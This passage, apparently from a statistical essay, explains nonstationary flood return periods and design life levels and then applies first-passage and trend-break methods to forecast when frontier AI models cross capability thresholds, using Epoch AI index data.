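| 40 | 6.8% | 71.4% | 33.1% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 88.8% | 39.5% |

With the trend, the mean wait for a first exceedance falls from 100 years to just under 31, mostly because very long waits disappear. About 80% of first exceedances come between years 9 and 51, compared with years 11 and 230 without the trend. Over the first ten years the trend adds little more than two percentage points to the risk, so someone planning for a single decade should care more about getting the starting probability right than the trend.

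Over longer periods, the starting probability matters less than it would if the distribution were stationary. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would lengthen the expected wait from 100 years to 200 under a stationary distribution, but only from 31 years to 41 with a trend of 0.05 a year. With a starting probability of 1%, doubling the trend to 0.1 a year shortens the expected wait from 31 years to 21.

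The river usually first exceeds the level in an unusually wet year, long before the trend line reaches it. The distribution's location takes 92 years to climb the 4.6 units to the level, three times the mean wait for the first exceedance, so a date read off the trend line is usually much too late.

Adding up enough terms to get the mean wait can be slow. *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends* (Calvani and Perona, 2026) shows when 1/p is accurate enough to use instead, based on how fast 1/p changes. If it changes by no more than 0.05 years per year, the error is about 5%. At that rate, a 100-year return period would shrink by about five years over a 100-year wait. In the Gumbel example, 1/p starts at 100 years and initially shrinks by about five years every year, a hundred times the limit, so it overstates the mean wait more than threefold. The paper's error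 figure assumes the trend is known, so it leaves out any error in estimating the trend.

### Two meanings of return period

When the distribution is stationary, a return period of 100 years means both that the mean wait for an exceedance is 100 years and that the expected number of exceedances in 100 years is one. With a trend, these two definitions can give different periods. In the Gumbel example, the mean wait is 31 years, but the yearly probabilities take between 36 and 37 years to add up to one expected exceedance.

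An engineer who wants to build a "100-year" flood wall therefore has to choose a definition. For the expected number of years with a flood over the wall to be one in the next hundred, the wall in the example must stand 8.0 units above the starting location. For the mean wait to be 100 years, it must stand 8.5 units above. Water would overtop the lower wall at some point in the century with a probability of 64%, and the higher one with a probability of 44%. (A wall built for a 1% chance in year 1 stands at 4.6 and would almost certainly fail.)

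Rootzén and Katz object to both definitions. If the expected number of exceedances over a period is one, and each year's probability is small, the chance of having none is about e^(−1), or 37%. A definition that sets the expected number to one therefore gives a risk of roughly 63% over the period, regardless of the trend or the period's length. They call this "completely unacceptable" where an exceedance would be a catastrophe.

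The mean wait has a different fault, because it depends on what happens after a structure has gone out of use. They illustrate this with an imaginary dike. The year's highest water level follows a GEV distribution with a shape of 0.1, and its location and scale both start at 1 and grow by 0.002 a year. If the growth never stops, the mean wait for water above 11.5 metres is 251 years. If it stops after 50 years, the mean wait is 788 years. A dike with a planned life of 50 years faces the same danger in both cases, since they differ only after those 50 years.

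### Risk over a design life

Their alternative, the design life level, starts from the period for which people need protection and the risk they will accept over that period. For the dike, the period is 2015 to 2064 and the acceptable risk is 5%. The analyst calculates the chance that the water stays below a given level in each of the 50 years, then multiplies the 50 chances together. The design life level is the level at which the product is 95%. For the dike it is 11.5 metres, compared with 10.9 if the analyst ignores the trend. A dike serving from 2065 to 2114 with the same 5% risk would need 12.6 metres.

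The same method applied to the Gumbel example gives a level 8.4 units above the starting location for a 5% risk of exceedance over 50 years, compared with 6.9 without the trend. The calculation depends only on the distribution during those 50 years.

A single probability for a whole period doesn't show when the risk is highest. For Fort Collins, Colorado, Rootzén and Katz estimated a 10% chance that at least one winter between 2021 and 2100 would stay above 24°F throughout. The yearly chance was negligible in 2021 but would reach 2.1% by 2100. They therefore suggest plotting the yearly risk as well. They also offer a stricter variant that caps the risk in the worst year. For the dike, a cap of 0.1% in any year requires a height of 12.0 metres.

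A design life level is still an estimate from limited data. At Manjimup, the daily rainfall with a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060 was estimated at 121 mm, with a standard error of 36 mm. That error assumes a straight-line trend. Rootzén and Katz warn that a straight line and a curve may look nearly the same over the observed years but lead to very different futures. They have no general rule for dealing with this, but they suggest, among other things, trying different assumptions, accepting less risk when the model is doubtful, and designing structures that engineers can strengthen later.

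### The dispute over stationarity

In 2008 Milly and colleagues declared that "stationarity is dead", arguing that human-made climate change was altering rainfall and river flow so widely that water planners should stop assuming stationarity by default. The slogan caught on, but it annoyed some statistically minded hydrologists.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, replied that stationarity is a property of models, and that rivers just change. A stationary model can produce plenty of change, including wet and dry spells that last for decades, so anyone with only 30 years of records may mistake half of a long swing for a trend. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would therefore use a nonstationary model only if the change is predictable "in deterministic terms", meaning as a definite function of time. Otherwise, they say, the model should be stationary,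 with a spread wide enough to cover the long swings. Even where the cause of a past change is known, as with paving, they prefer to adjust the old records to expected future conditions and then use a stationary model.

Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, also stressed how much these long swings complicate the statistics, and suggested that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one that may not match reality. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, argued that using nonstationary models unnecessarily can make predictions worse. *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, a conference abstract by the same pair, adds that in longer records, upward trends have often turned downward and downward trends upward.

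A model with a trend can predict a changing river worse than a model without one, because the analyst has to estimate the slope, and the effect of any error in it grows with the distance of the forecast. A constant forecast misses by the true slope times the distance from the middle of the record to the forecast year. A fitted straight line typically misses by the standard error of the slope times that same distance. Both also share a small error in the average level. Since the distance is the same for both, the constant forecast has a lower average squared error whenever the true slope is smaller than the standard error of the fitted one.

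In the Gumbel example, with a true slope of 0.05 and a forecast 30 years ahead, the constant and the fitted line have the same typical error when the record is about 20 years long. With 10 years of data, the constant typically misses by 1.8 units and the line by 4.9. With 50 years, the constant misses by 2.7 and the line by 0.7. These figures hold if deviations from the trend are independent from year to year. If wet years tend to follow wet years, the slope is harder to estimate, and the line needs a longer record to be more accurate than the constant.

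Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, found something similar with real rivers. They added confidence intervals to three published nonstationary flood analyses, of Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They concluded that when analysts infer the form of the trend from the data alone, uncertainty about that form can cancel any practical gain in accuracy, and a wrong form can easily give physically inconsistent results. They recommend a nonstationary model only if a well-defined mechanism drives the change, because the calculation assumes that the same trend holds for the whole design life.

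Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, conceded much of this. They agreed that every model needs a stationary random component and that extra parameters make estimates less certain, and said they had never proposed to find climate trends from river records alone. They want estimates that combine physical theory, climate models, river data and expert opinion. But they asked whether planners should ignore the uncertainty from climate change just because it is hard to quantify. Failing to detect a trend is weak evidence that there is none when there is good reason to expect one and noise could easily hide it. They also pointed out a small inconsistency in their critics' position. Lins and Cohn, like Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, allow planners to assume a wider spread in future than in the past, but a spread that widens over time is itself a form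 of nonstationarity.

The two camps agree that a trend fitted to a short record deserves little trust, and that a known mechanism can justify a trend. British practice is more conservative than either principle requires. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, a government report, UK analysts routinely assume stationarity when they estimate extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges, and the only exception is mean sea level.

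The hard case is a trend whose direction is clear from theory but whose size is not. Here Milly and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least if the analyst includes uncertainty about the slope in the calculation. Suppose that in the Gumbel example the slope is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.05. The chance of an exceedance within ten years is then 12.4%, almost the same as the 11.9% for a slope known to be 0.05. Within 50 years it is 70%, compared with 89% for the known slope and 39.5% for no trend. The mean wait is about 61 years, twice that for the known slope, because waits can be very long if there is no trend. Uncertainty about the trend therefore affects probabilities over short periods least, which is another reason to prefer them to mean waits.

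Milly and colleagues acknowledged that no agreed replacement for stationarity had emerged by 2015. Calvani and Perona still open their 2026 paper with the two rival slogans, and note that practitioners often avoid nonstationary methods because trends are uncertain and the tools are complicated.

### Record-shattering extremes

A flood can exceed a fixed level or the previous record. Climate scientists call an event record-shattering if it beats the old record by a wide margin. In *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes*, Fischer, Sippel and Knutti (2021) found that the chance of such events depends more on how fast the climate is warming than on how warm it already is.

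The Gumbel distribution shows how this can happen. Keep the scale at 1, and suppose the location has been rising by b a year for a long time. The highest of all past yearly maxima then also follows a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1. The chance that this year's maximum beats it by at least m works out as

r/(1 + r), where r = e^(−m) × (e^b − 1)

The location drops out of the formula. A higher location raises this year's maximum, but the location was nearly as high in recent years, so the record to beat is higher too. The formula still depends on b, the rate at which the location rises.

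With b = 0.05, this river breaks its record in 4.9% of years and breaks it by 2 units or more in 0.69% of years. Doubling the rate of rise increases the chance of breaking the record by 2 units or more to 1.4%. If the location levels off, that chance falls to 0.27% by the thirtieth year, even though floods above any fixed level remain as common as they were at the end of the rise.

The effect is stronger for quantities whose distribution has a negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper limit. Once the record is within 2 units of that limit, no event can beat it by more than 2 units unless the distribution moves.

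## Computing the chance that the next model crosses

Flood forecasting supplies two tools that also work for AI models: an exceedance probability that changes from one period to the next, and a formula that turns a series of these probabilities into a waiting time. Hydrologists, however, often have decades of yearly maxima from one river, whereas Epoch AI lists only 13 models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, which gives 12 jumps. A river also falls again after a flood, so next year's maximum is nearly independent of this year's. Each generation of AI models starts from roughly where the last one ended, so its chance of crossing depends on what earlier generations achieved.

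The difference affects how often records are set. When values are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the nth value has a 1/n chance of being a record, whatever the distribution's shape, as *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) explains. The ECI included 168 models when Epoch AI counted its leaders. The rule predicts about six records for that many models, but there were 18 from GPT-4 onwards.

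Forecasting a crossing is therefore mainly a first-passage problem, which means working out when a quantity that drifts upwards with some randomness first reaches a fixed threshold. Extreme value statistics is still useful for estimating one input, the chance of a jump far larger than usual.

### One generation

Let g be the gap, m the yearly rate of progress and Δ the time to the next generation in years. The expected jump is mΔ. The actual jump will differ from it by a random amount with standard deviation s. For the next model to cross, luck has to supply at least g − mΔ. If the jumps follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of that is

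p = Φ((mΔ − g)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. When the expected jump equals the gap, p is one half.

This example uses invented values for the gap (6 index points), the time between generations (a quarter of a year) and the standard deviation of the jump (3 points). The rate of progress, 15.5 points a year, comes from Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* from December 2025. The expected jump is 15.5 × 0.25, or 3.9 points, which is 2.1 points short of the gap. That shortfall is 0.71 standard deviations, and Φ(−0.71) is 0.24, so the next model has a 24% chance of crossing the threshold.

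Epoch AI's scores give some idea of realistic inputs. OpenAI improved on its own best model nine times between September 2024 and April 2026, once every 65 days on average. The gains averaged 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0, which scales up to about 2.4 points over a quarter. Using that spread in the example instead of 3 would lower the chance from 24% to 19%. Keeping the spread at 3 but using Epoch AI's later estimate of the rate, 14 points a year, would lower the chance from 24% to 20%.

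A forecaster who raises the rate of improvement should probably also widen the spread. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the falling costs of 53 technologies and found that those that improved faster also varied more from year to year. Their fitted line gives a spread of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both on a logarithmic scale. They knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship, and it may not hold for an index of AI ability.

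The answer also depends on what counts as a generation. If the developer in the example released a model every six weeks at the same yearly rate of progress, the expected jump would be 1.9 points with a spread of 2.1, and the chance that the next model crosses would be only 3%. The chance of crossing within the quarter would be about the same as before, with most of it coming from the second release. In defining a threshold for accelerated AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares a company's new model with one of its own models from at least three months earlier, so that frequent small updates don't make fast progress look slow. Its preferred date for a model is the end of training. A developer planning safeguards should use the same date, because a threshold that imposes duties during development can be crossed long before release.

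The formula treats Δ as known, but the gaps between Epoch AI's records ranged from 16 to 104 days, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. If the one-quarter gap in the example were equally uncertain relative to its length, the chance would rise from 24% to about 28%. A forecaster who estimates s from raw jumps has already included this uncertainty, since some of those jumps were large only because they came after longer gaps.

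### Starting from the last model or from the trend line

The one-generation formula starts from the latest model's capability. It assumes that capability follows a random walk with drift, in which each generation adds an expected gain plus a random shock that carries over to later generations. A forecaster could instead fit a straight line through the records and treat each model's distance from the line as a one-off.

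Epoch AI takes the second approach in its September 2026 forecast of the next record-setting model. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the benchmark data, adds the typical scatter of models around the line, and pools the results. For a model released on 12 November 2026, the line gives 168.0 and the 90% interval runs from 164.5 to 174.1. The pooled results also give the chance of crossing a threshold, which is 5% for a threshold at 174.1. The interval extends 6.1 points above the line but only 3.5 below it, so a symmetrical bell curve would understate how far above the line the model could score.

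The two approaches give the most different forecasts just after an unusually good model comes out. Suppose the best model in the example is 2 points above the line. (GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line at its release in April 2026.) The random walk still gives a 24% chance of a crossing. In a forecast from the line, the next model is back on the line on average, which cuts the expected jump to 1.9 points and the chance of a crossing to 8%.

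Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. The random walk was more accurate on average than a fitted line, especially at short range. That supports starting from the latest model's score, but benchmark scores contain more measurement error than most prices do. If a model scores too high by luck, its successor's jump will look small. Among Epoch AI's 12 jumps, large ones do tend slightly to precede small ones, but the correlation is only about −0.2, and 12 values are too few to distinguish that from zero. A sensible estimate probably lies between 8% and 24%, closer to 24% if the latest model has done well on many independent tests.

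### Errors in the inputs

The gap is never known exactly. Both the current score and the threshold's position on the scale are estimates, and so is the rate. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, their variances add to that of the jump:

p = Φ((mΔ − g)/√(s² + c² + h² + (Δu)²))

where c is the standard error of the current score, h that of the threshold's position and u that of the yearly rate. Suppose the forecaster can place the threshold only to within a standard error of 4 points. The combined spread grows from 3 to 5 points, and the chance of a crossing rises from 24% to 34%.

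Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, 159.3 to 165.8, implies a standard error of about 2 points for the current score. The 90% interval for the rate of 15.5 points a year was 13 to 18, which implies a standard error of 1.5 points. The total variance divides up as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the threshold | 4.0 | 55% |
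| Size of the jump | 3.0 | 31% |
| Current score | 2.0 | 14% |
| Rate, over one quarter | 0.4 | less than 1% |

The chance that the next model crosses the threshold is now 35%. Uncertainty about the rate of progress hardly affects the forecast over a single generation, even though the rate gets most of the attention in debates about AI. If shocks persist, as in a random walk, 12 jumps like Epoch AI's are enough to estimate the rate only to within about 3 points a year, twice the error implied by the published interval. Over a quarter, that error adds less than a point of uncertainty. A developer worried about its next model would learn more from working out where the threshold lies than from refining its estimate of the rate.

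Extra uncertainty raises p here because the expected result falls short of the threshold, so widening the bell curve puts more of it above the threshold. If the gap were 2 points, the expected jump would clear it, and the same 4-point uncertainty would lower the chance from 73% to 65%. A developer that ignores this uncertainty will therefore underestimate the risk of a crossing it considers unlikely and overestimate the risk of one it expects.

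The 34% includes a 7% chance that the current model is already over the threshold, given a gap of 6 ± 4 points. If good tests have ruled that out, the forecaster should drop those cases and rescale the rest, which lowers the chance that the next model crosses to 29%. If nobody has tested the current model well enough, the 7% chance is a reason to do so before training the next one.

The errors in the threshold and the current score may also be correlated. If experts placed the threshold using earlier models' scores on the same index, an error that shifts every score equally doesn't change the gap between the two, so adding both errors in full overstates the uncertainty. The formula understates the uncertainty if the threshold comes from a narrow cyber test and the current score from a general index, because it has no term for how much the model's cyber skill may differ from its overall score.

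### Unusually large jumps

A normal distribution with the example's mean and standard deviation gives a 10% chance of a negative jump, which is impossible if a generation is defined as an improvement on the best model so far. It also gives almost no chance of a very large jump. The table compares it with two distributions that have the same mean and standard deviation. The gamma distribution is skewed to the right and has no negative values. Student's t with three degrees of freedom is symmetrical, like the normal distribution, but has much heavier tails.

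| Gap (points) | Normal | Gamma | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 52% | 68% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 15% |
| 15 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

At a gap of 6 points, both alternative distributions give a lower chance than the normal distribution. A few enormous jumps account for much of their spread, so a typical jump is closer to the average than it would be under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. At 15 points, only an enormous jump would cross the threshold, and the normal distribution understates the chance by a factor of 40 or more. The error from choosing the wrong distribution is therefore tolerable when the threshold is one or two ordinary jumps away, but the estimate for a distant threshold depends mostly on that choice.

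The evidence for heavy tails is mixed. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of them in their forecast errors. In Epoch AI's record, OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record-holder, o1-mini, by 6.0 points, nearly double the next-largest jump. Including o1's jump raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.5. A normal distribution fitted to all 12 jumps would produce one that large about once in 170 draws. But o1 arrived 96 days after o1-mini, instead of the usual 53, and o1-mini was a small version of the same series, so the jump may reflect the order of releases more than a heavy tail.

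Extreme value statistics can describe such a tail but cannot estimate it from so little data. With 12 observations instead of Manjimup's 75, the standard error of the shape parameter would be about 0.2, wide enough to include both a tail with an upper limit and a very heavy one. The shape matters more here than in a series without a trend, where the 1/n rule holds for every distribution. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) derives separate results for drifting values in each extreme-value class. When the gap is large, reporting the range across several distributions is better than picking one.

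### Two or more generations

If the next model in the example falls short, its successor will usually start closer to the threshold. The expected gain over two generations is 7.75 points. Because the variances of two independent jumps add, the spread is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, and the second model has a 66% chance of scoring above the threshold. Including the few cases in which the first model crosses but the second scores below the threshold, the chance of a crossing within two generations is 67%.

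The waiting-time formula for floods still works if each generation's probability is conditional on no earlier crossing. Here those probabilities are 24% for the first generation and 57% for the second. The chance of no crossing in either is 0.76 × 0.43, or 33%, so the chance of a crossing by the second generation is 67%. Using 24% for both generations would give only 42%, because it ignores the shrinking gap.

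Another mistake is to forecast each model's score separately. Such forecasts would give a 24% chance that the first model is above the line and a 66% chance that the second is, and multiplying the chances of falling short gives a 74% chance of at least one crossing. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that separate forecasts for each step cannot determine a probability like this one, because many joint distributions are consistent with them. Here it could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. It is 66% if the second model is above the line whenever the first is, which is nearly the case for successive AI models, and 90% if the two are never above it together.

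An error in the forecaster's estimate of the rate also affects every generation. Suppose the rate in the example is equally likely to be 8 or 23 points a year, which keeps the average at 15.5. The next model's chance of crossing is 9% at the slow rate and 47% at the fast one, an average of 28%. If it falls short, the probability of the slow rate rises from 50% to 63%, and the second model's chance of crossing is 47%. A forecaster who kept weighting the two rates equally would put the second model's chance at 54% and the chance of a crossing within two generations at 67%, instead of the correct 62%.

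The error grows with the horizon. Four generations, or one year, bring the latest model above the threshold with a probability of 94% if the rate is known to be 15.5, but only 81% if it might be 8 or 23. The chance that it is still below is more than three times as high. Farmer and Lafond give a general formula for this. When a forecaster estimates the rate from n past jumps, the variance of a forecast k jumps ahead is proportional to

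k + k²/n

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. With 12 past jumps, the error in the rate adds 8% to the variance one jump ahead but doubles it 12 jumps ahead. Because the forecaster must also estimate the spread from the same data, the errors follow Student's t distribution instead of a normal distribution. For the next model in the example, both corrections raise the chance of crossing only from 24% to 25.5%.

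Jumps can depend on each other even when the rate is known. Farmer and Lafond found that large yearly changes in cost tended to follow other large changes. If successive jumps in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the spread after two generations would be 5.2 points instead of 4.2, and the chance that the second model is above the line would fall from 66% to 63%.

Simulation handles all these links without special formulas. For questions about first crossings, Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend giving forecasts as complete simulated paths. For each path, a forecaster draws one rate, one current score and one threshold position, keeps them fixed, and then draws a jump for every generation until the path crosses the threshold. The share of paths that have crossed by a given generation is the estimated chance of a crossing by then. Drawing a new rate or threshold position for every generation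 would wrongly let the errors average out.

### Continuous progress

If developers improved their models in a stream of tiny steps, capability would follow a continuous random walk with a yearly drift of m and a spread that grows with the square root of time. Write v for the spread after one year, which is s/√Δ, or 6 points in the example. The time of the first crossing then follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian, and the chance of a crossing by time t is

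Φ((mt − g)/(v√t)) + e^(2mg/v²) × Φ(−(mt + g)/(v√t))

The first term is the one-generation formula, which gives the chance of being above the line at time t. The second term adds the chance of paths that reached the line earlier but are below it at time t. In the example, the chance of a crossing is 33% within three months, 76% within six months and 97% within a year.

The three-month figure is higher than the 24% for a single generation because a continuous path can reach the threshold between releases and then fall back below it. The 24% figure suits a developer that replaces one model with another every quarter. A developer that keeps training and updating the same model and giving it new tools is closer to the continuous case, although real ability does not rise and fall as freely as a random walk.

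The mean wait in the continuous version is g/m, which is 4.6 months here. Unlike in the Gumbel flood example, this equals the time the trend line takes to reach the threshold, because good and bad luck both persist in a random walk and cancel out in the mean. The median wait is shorter, at 3.9 months, because a few slow paths take very long and raise the mean.

### Overshoot

The average wait is longer when progress comes in separate generations than when it is continuous, because the model that crosses the threshold usually lands beyond it. If jumps are independent and have the same average, the mean number of jumps needed to cross times the mean jump equals the gap plus the mean overshoot. In the example, the mean overshoot is about 2.9 points, which brings the average total distance to 8.9 points. Covering it takes 2.3 generations on average, or just under seven months, compared with 4.6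 months for continuous progress.

Overshoot is large because a big jump covers more of the scale than a small one, so it is more likely to cross any given threshold. If a threshold is placed at random between the first and last of Epoch AI's 13 records, 136.6 and 162.5, the jump to o1 has a 23% chance of crossing it because it covers 23% of that range, even though it is only one of 12 jumps (8%). The jump that crosses averages 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for all jumps, and the crossing model lands 1.6 points above the threshold on average.

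The effect is stronger when the next model has to cross a wide gap. In the example, the jumps large enough to cross it average 7.8 points, twice the ordinary 3.9. A developer whose model has just crossed unexpectedly should therefore suspect that its other abilities have also risen more than usual, and test for the next higher threshold.

Epoch AI's way of counting records also distorts this calculation. It treats any increase as a new record, even one within the margin of error, and two of its 12 jumps are smaller than half a point. Counting only clear improvements would merge small jumps into larger ones and raise the average overshoot. A heavier-tailed distribution of jump sizes would also raise it.

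### Several developers

The waiting time until any developer crosses is the shortest of the developers' individual waiting times. If two independent developers are both in the same position as the one in the example, the chance that at least one of them crosses is 42% in the next generation and 89% within two generations.

Developers far behind the leaders add little to the chance of a crossing. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. In the example, a developer that far behind would be 14 points short of the threshold, and its next model would have about a 0.04% chance of crossing, or 0.5% with Student's t. A forecaster should therefore count only the developers near the front. In November 2026 there were at least two, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI in Hong's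 comparison.

Shared methods and hardware make developers' jumps correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the two equal developers crosses in the next generation is 37% instead of 42%.

Uncertainty about a shared threshold makes the two developers' outcomes correlated, even if their research has nothing in common. Suppose the threshold's position again has a standard error of 4 points and is the same for both. Each developer has a 34% chance of crossing, so treating the two as independent gives a 56% chance that at least one crosses. The correct figure is 46%, because a threshold that is lower or higher than expected shifts both developers' chances in the same direction.

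A government that cares only about the first crossing by anyone can avoid estimating these correlations by forecasting the overall record directly, as Epoch AI does, because the record already reflects whatever the developers have in common. But Epoch AI forecasts index scores, so the government would still have to add the uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold estimate had a standard error of 4 points, the 5% chance of crossing a threshold at 174.1 by mid-November would more than double.

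## When the rate of progress itself changes

The running example assumes that capability keeps rising by 15.5 points a year. If the rate had recently doubled to 31 points, the next model's chance of crossing the threshold would be 72% instead of 24%. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the rate has changed, but usually has only a few models released since the suspected change to judge from.

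### Finding a trend break

A trend break is a date at which the rate of progress changes. To look for one, an analyst fits a straight line through the scores of successive record-setting models, then picks a date and fits separate lines to the models before and after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

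The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, does this for a date chosen in advance. Let R₁ be the sum of squared distances from the single line, R₂ the same sum for the two lines, and n the number of models. The test statistic is

F = ((R₁ − R₂)/2) / (R₂/(n − 4))

The 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second slope and a second intercept), and n − 4 is the number of data points minus the four fitted parameters. If there is no break and the scatter is normal and independent, the probability of an F at least this large is (R₂/R₁)^((n − 4)/2). If two lines halve the sum of squares for 12 models, the probability of a reduction at least that large is (1/2)⁴, or 6%, which misses the usual 5% standard. With 20 models it is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%.

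Analysts rarely choose the date of a break in advance. They try many dates and report the one that fits best, which makes a good fit by chance more likely. If the search amounted to four independent tries, a result with a 6% chance of occurring by coincidence in each try would occur at least once about 22% of the time. The sup-F test corrects for this by comparing the largest F statistic across all the dates with the largest F statistics that the same search produces in data without a break. An analyst can simulate thousands of series with a constant rate of progress, search each one in the same way, and count how often its largest F exceeds the one from the real data. If shocks persist, as in a random walk, the simulated series need the same persistence, because a few models in a row that land above the trend by chance can look like a new slope.

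Separate lines fitted before and after a break can differ in height as well as slope. A step in height raises all later models by the same amount without changing the rate of progress, whereas a change in slope moves them further from the old line every year. One model after the break is not enough to distinguish a step from a change in slope.

### Speed against false alarms

A developer that waits for conclusive evidence of an acceleration may get it only after training a model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Suppose it releases four models a year, and their scores scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it treats any score more than 2 points above the line as a sign of acceleration, it has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of steady progress. Raising the cutoff to 4 points reduces that chance to 9%, but it also delays detection.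 If the rate of progress doubles, the average score takes about three months to rise 4 points above the old line, compared with six weeks for 2 points. If the rate increases by only 25%, the average takes a year to rise 4 points above the line.

Ho and colleagues tested a more elaborate detector on synthetic benchmark scores. They made capability accelerate at a known date, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted a trend with a bend at whichever date matched the estimates best. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor. With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if every model accelerated. Increasing the noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the acceleration made little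 difference.

The detector also gave false alarms in 38% of the series that had no acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the rate has doubled, an alarm from a detector with a 38% false-alarm rate raises that probability only to about 40%, even if the detector never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

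### Breaks in the record

On real data, the same method estimated a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, measured on the original scale. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling required to trigger the alarm. The likely cause of the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, five months after the estimated break, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

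METR found a similar acceleration in time horizons, whose doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, making growth 1.75 times as fast. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both series cover many of the same models. More recent horizons are too uncertain to show whether the pace has changed again. METR's estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, imply a doubling every 2.5 months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with doubling times from 1.2 to 4.9 months, and METR revised its test between the two measurements.

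The sharpest recent change in the rate of progress appears in a test of research skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and had them design experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Among frontier models, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3.

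The break disappeared, however, when Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results and ignored computing time. That measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. One possible explanation is diminishing returns from experiments. If the expert's last few improvements took many hours, a model only slightly better than the expert could match the final result in far less time. A break in one measure therefore does not show that capability as a whole has accelerated. The choice of measure also greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a published model of AI timelines, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

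### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a test for acceleration. Anthropic took its own version of the capability index and kept only the Claude models that had advanced its frontier. It then split the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, each time dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it.

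The ratio of the rate of progress after the break to the rate before it ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3, depending on which model marked the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8, and with the break at Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 2.0. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the details.

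The estimates differ so much because they spread the amount by which one model beat the trend over different lengths of time. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its predecessors. Spread over two months, that gap adds 35 points a year to the slope, but over six months it adds only 12. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend at the time. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but did not know whether the faster pace would last.

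The next models' scores suggest that it did not. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were less capable than Mythos Preview, fell on the old trend. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test because it advanced the frontier. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points in about two months is close to the old rate. Anthropic reasoned that compounding gains would have put Mythos 5 further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview, but the two were about equally far above it.

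Claude Opus 5 complicated this in July by becoming the first Opus model to score above the trend, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". By September the evidence was stronger. If the rate had risen from 15.5 to 28.8, Claude Mythos 5.1 should have been about 5 points further above the old line than Mythos Preview was five months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that its margin was similar to those of other recent Mythos models. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that raised the trend line without changing its slope. Mythos 5.1's confidence interval is almost 11 points wide, so this conclusion depends more on the similar margins of several models than on any single score.

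Epoch AI's public index showed no doubling by September either, as its estimated rate had slipped from 15.5 points a year to 14.

After a step, a forecaster should raise the starting point and keep the old rate. The gap to the next threshold shrinks once, by the size of the step. A forecaster who switched to 28.8 points a year in April would have correctly estimated the smaller gap but expected it to close almost twice as fast as it did. The step also supports starting forecasts from the latest model instead of the old trend line, since Mythos Preview's successors stayed as far above that line as it was.

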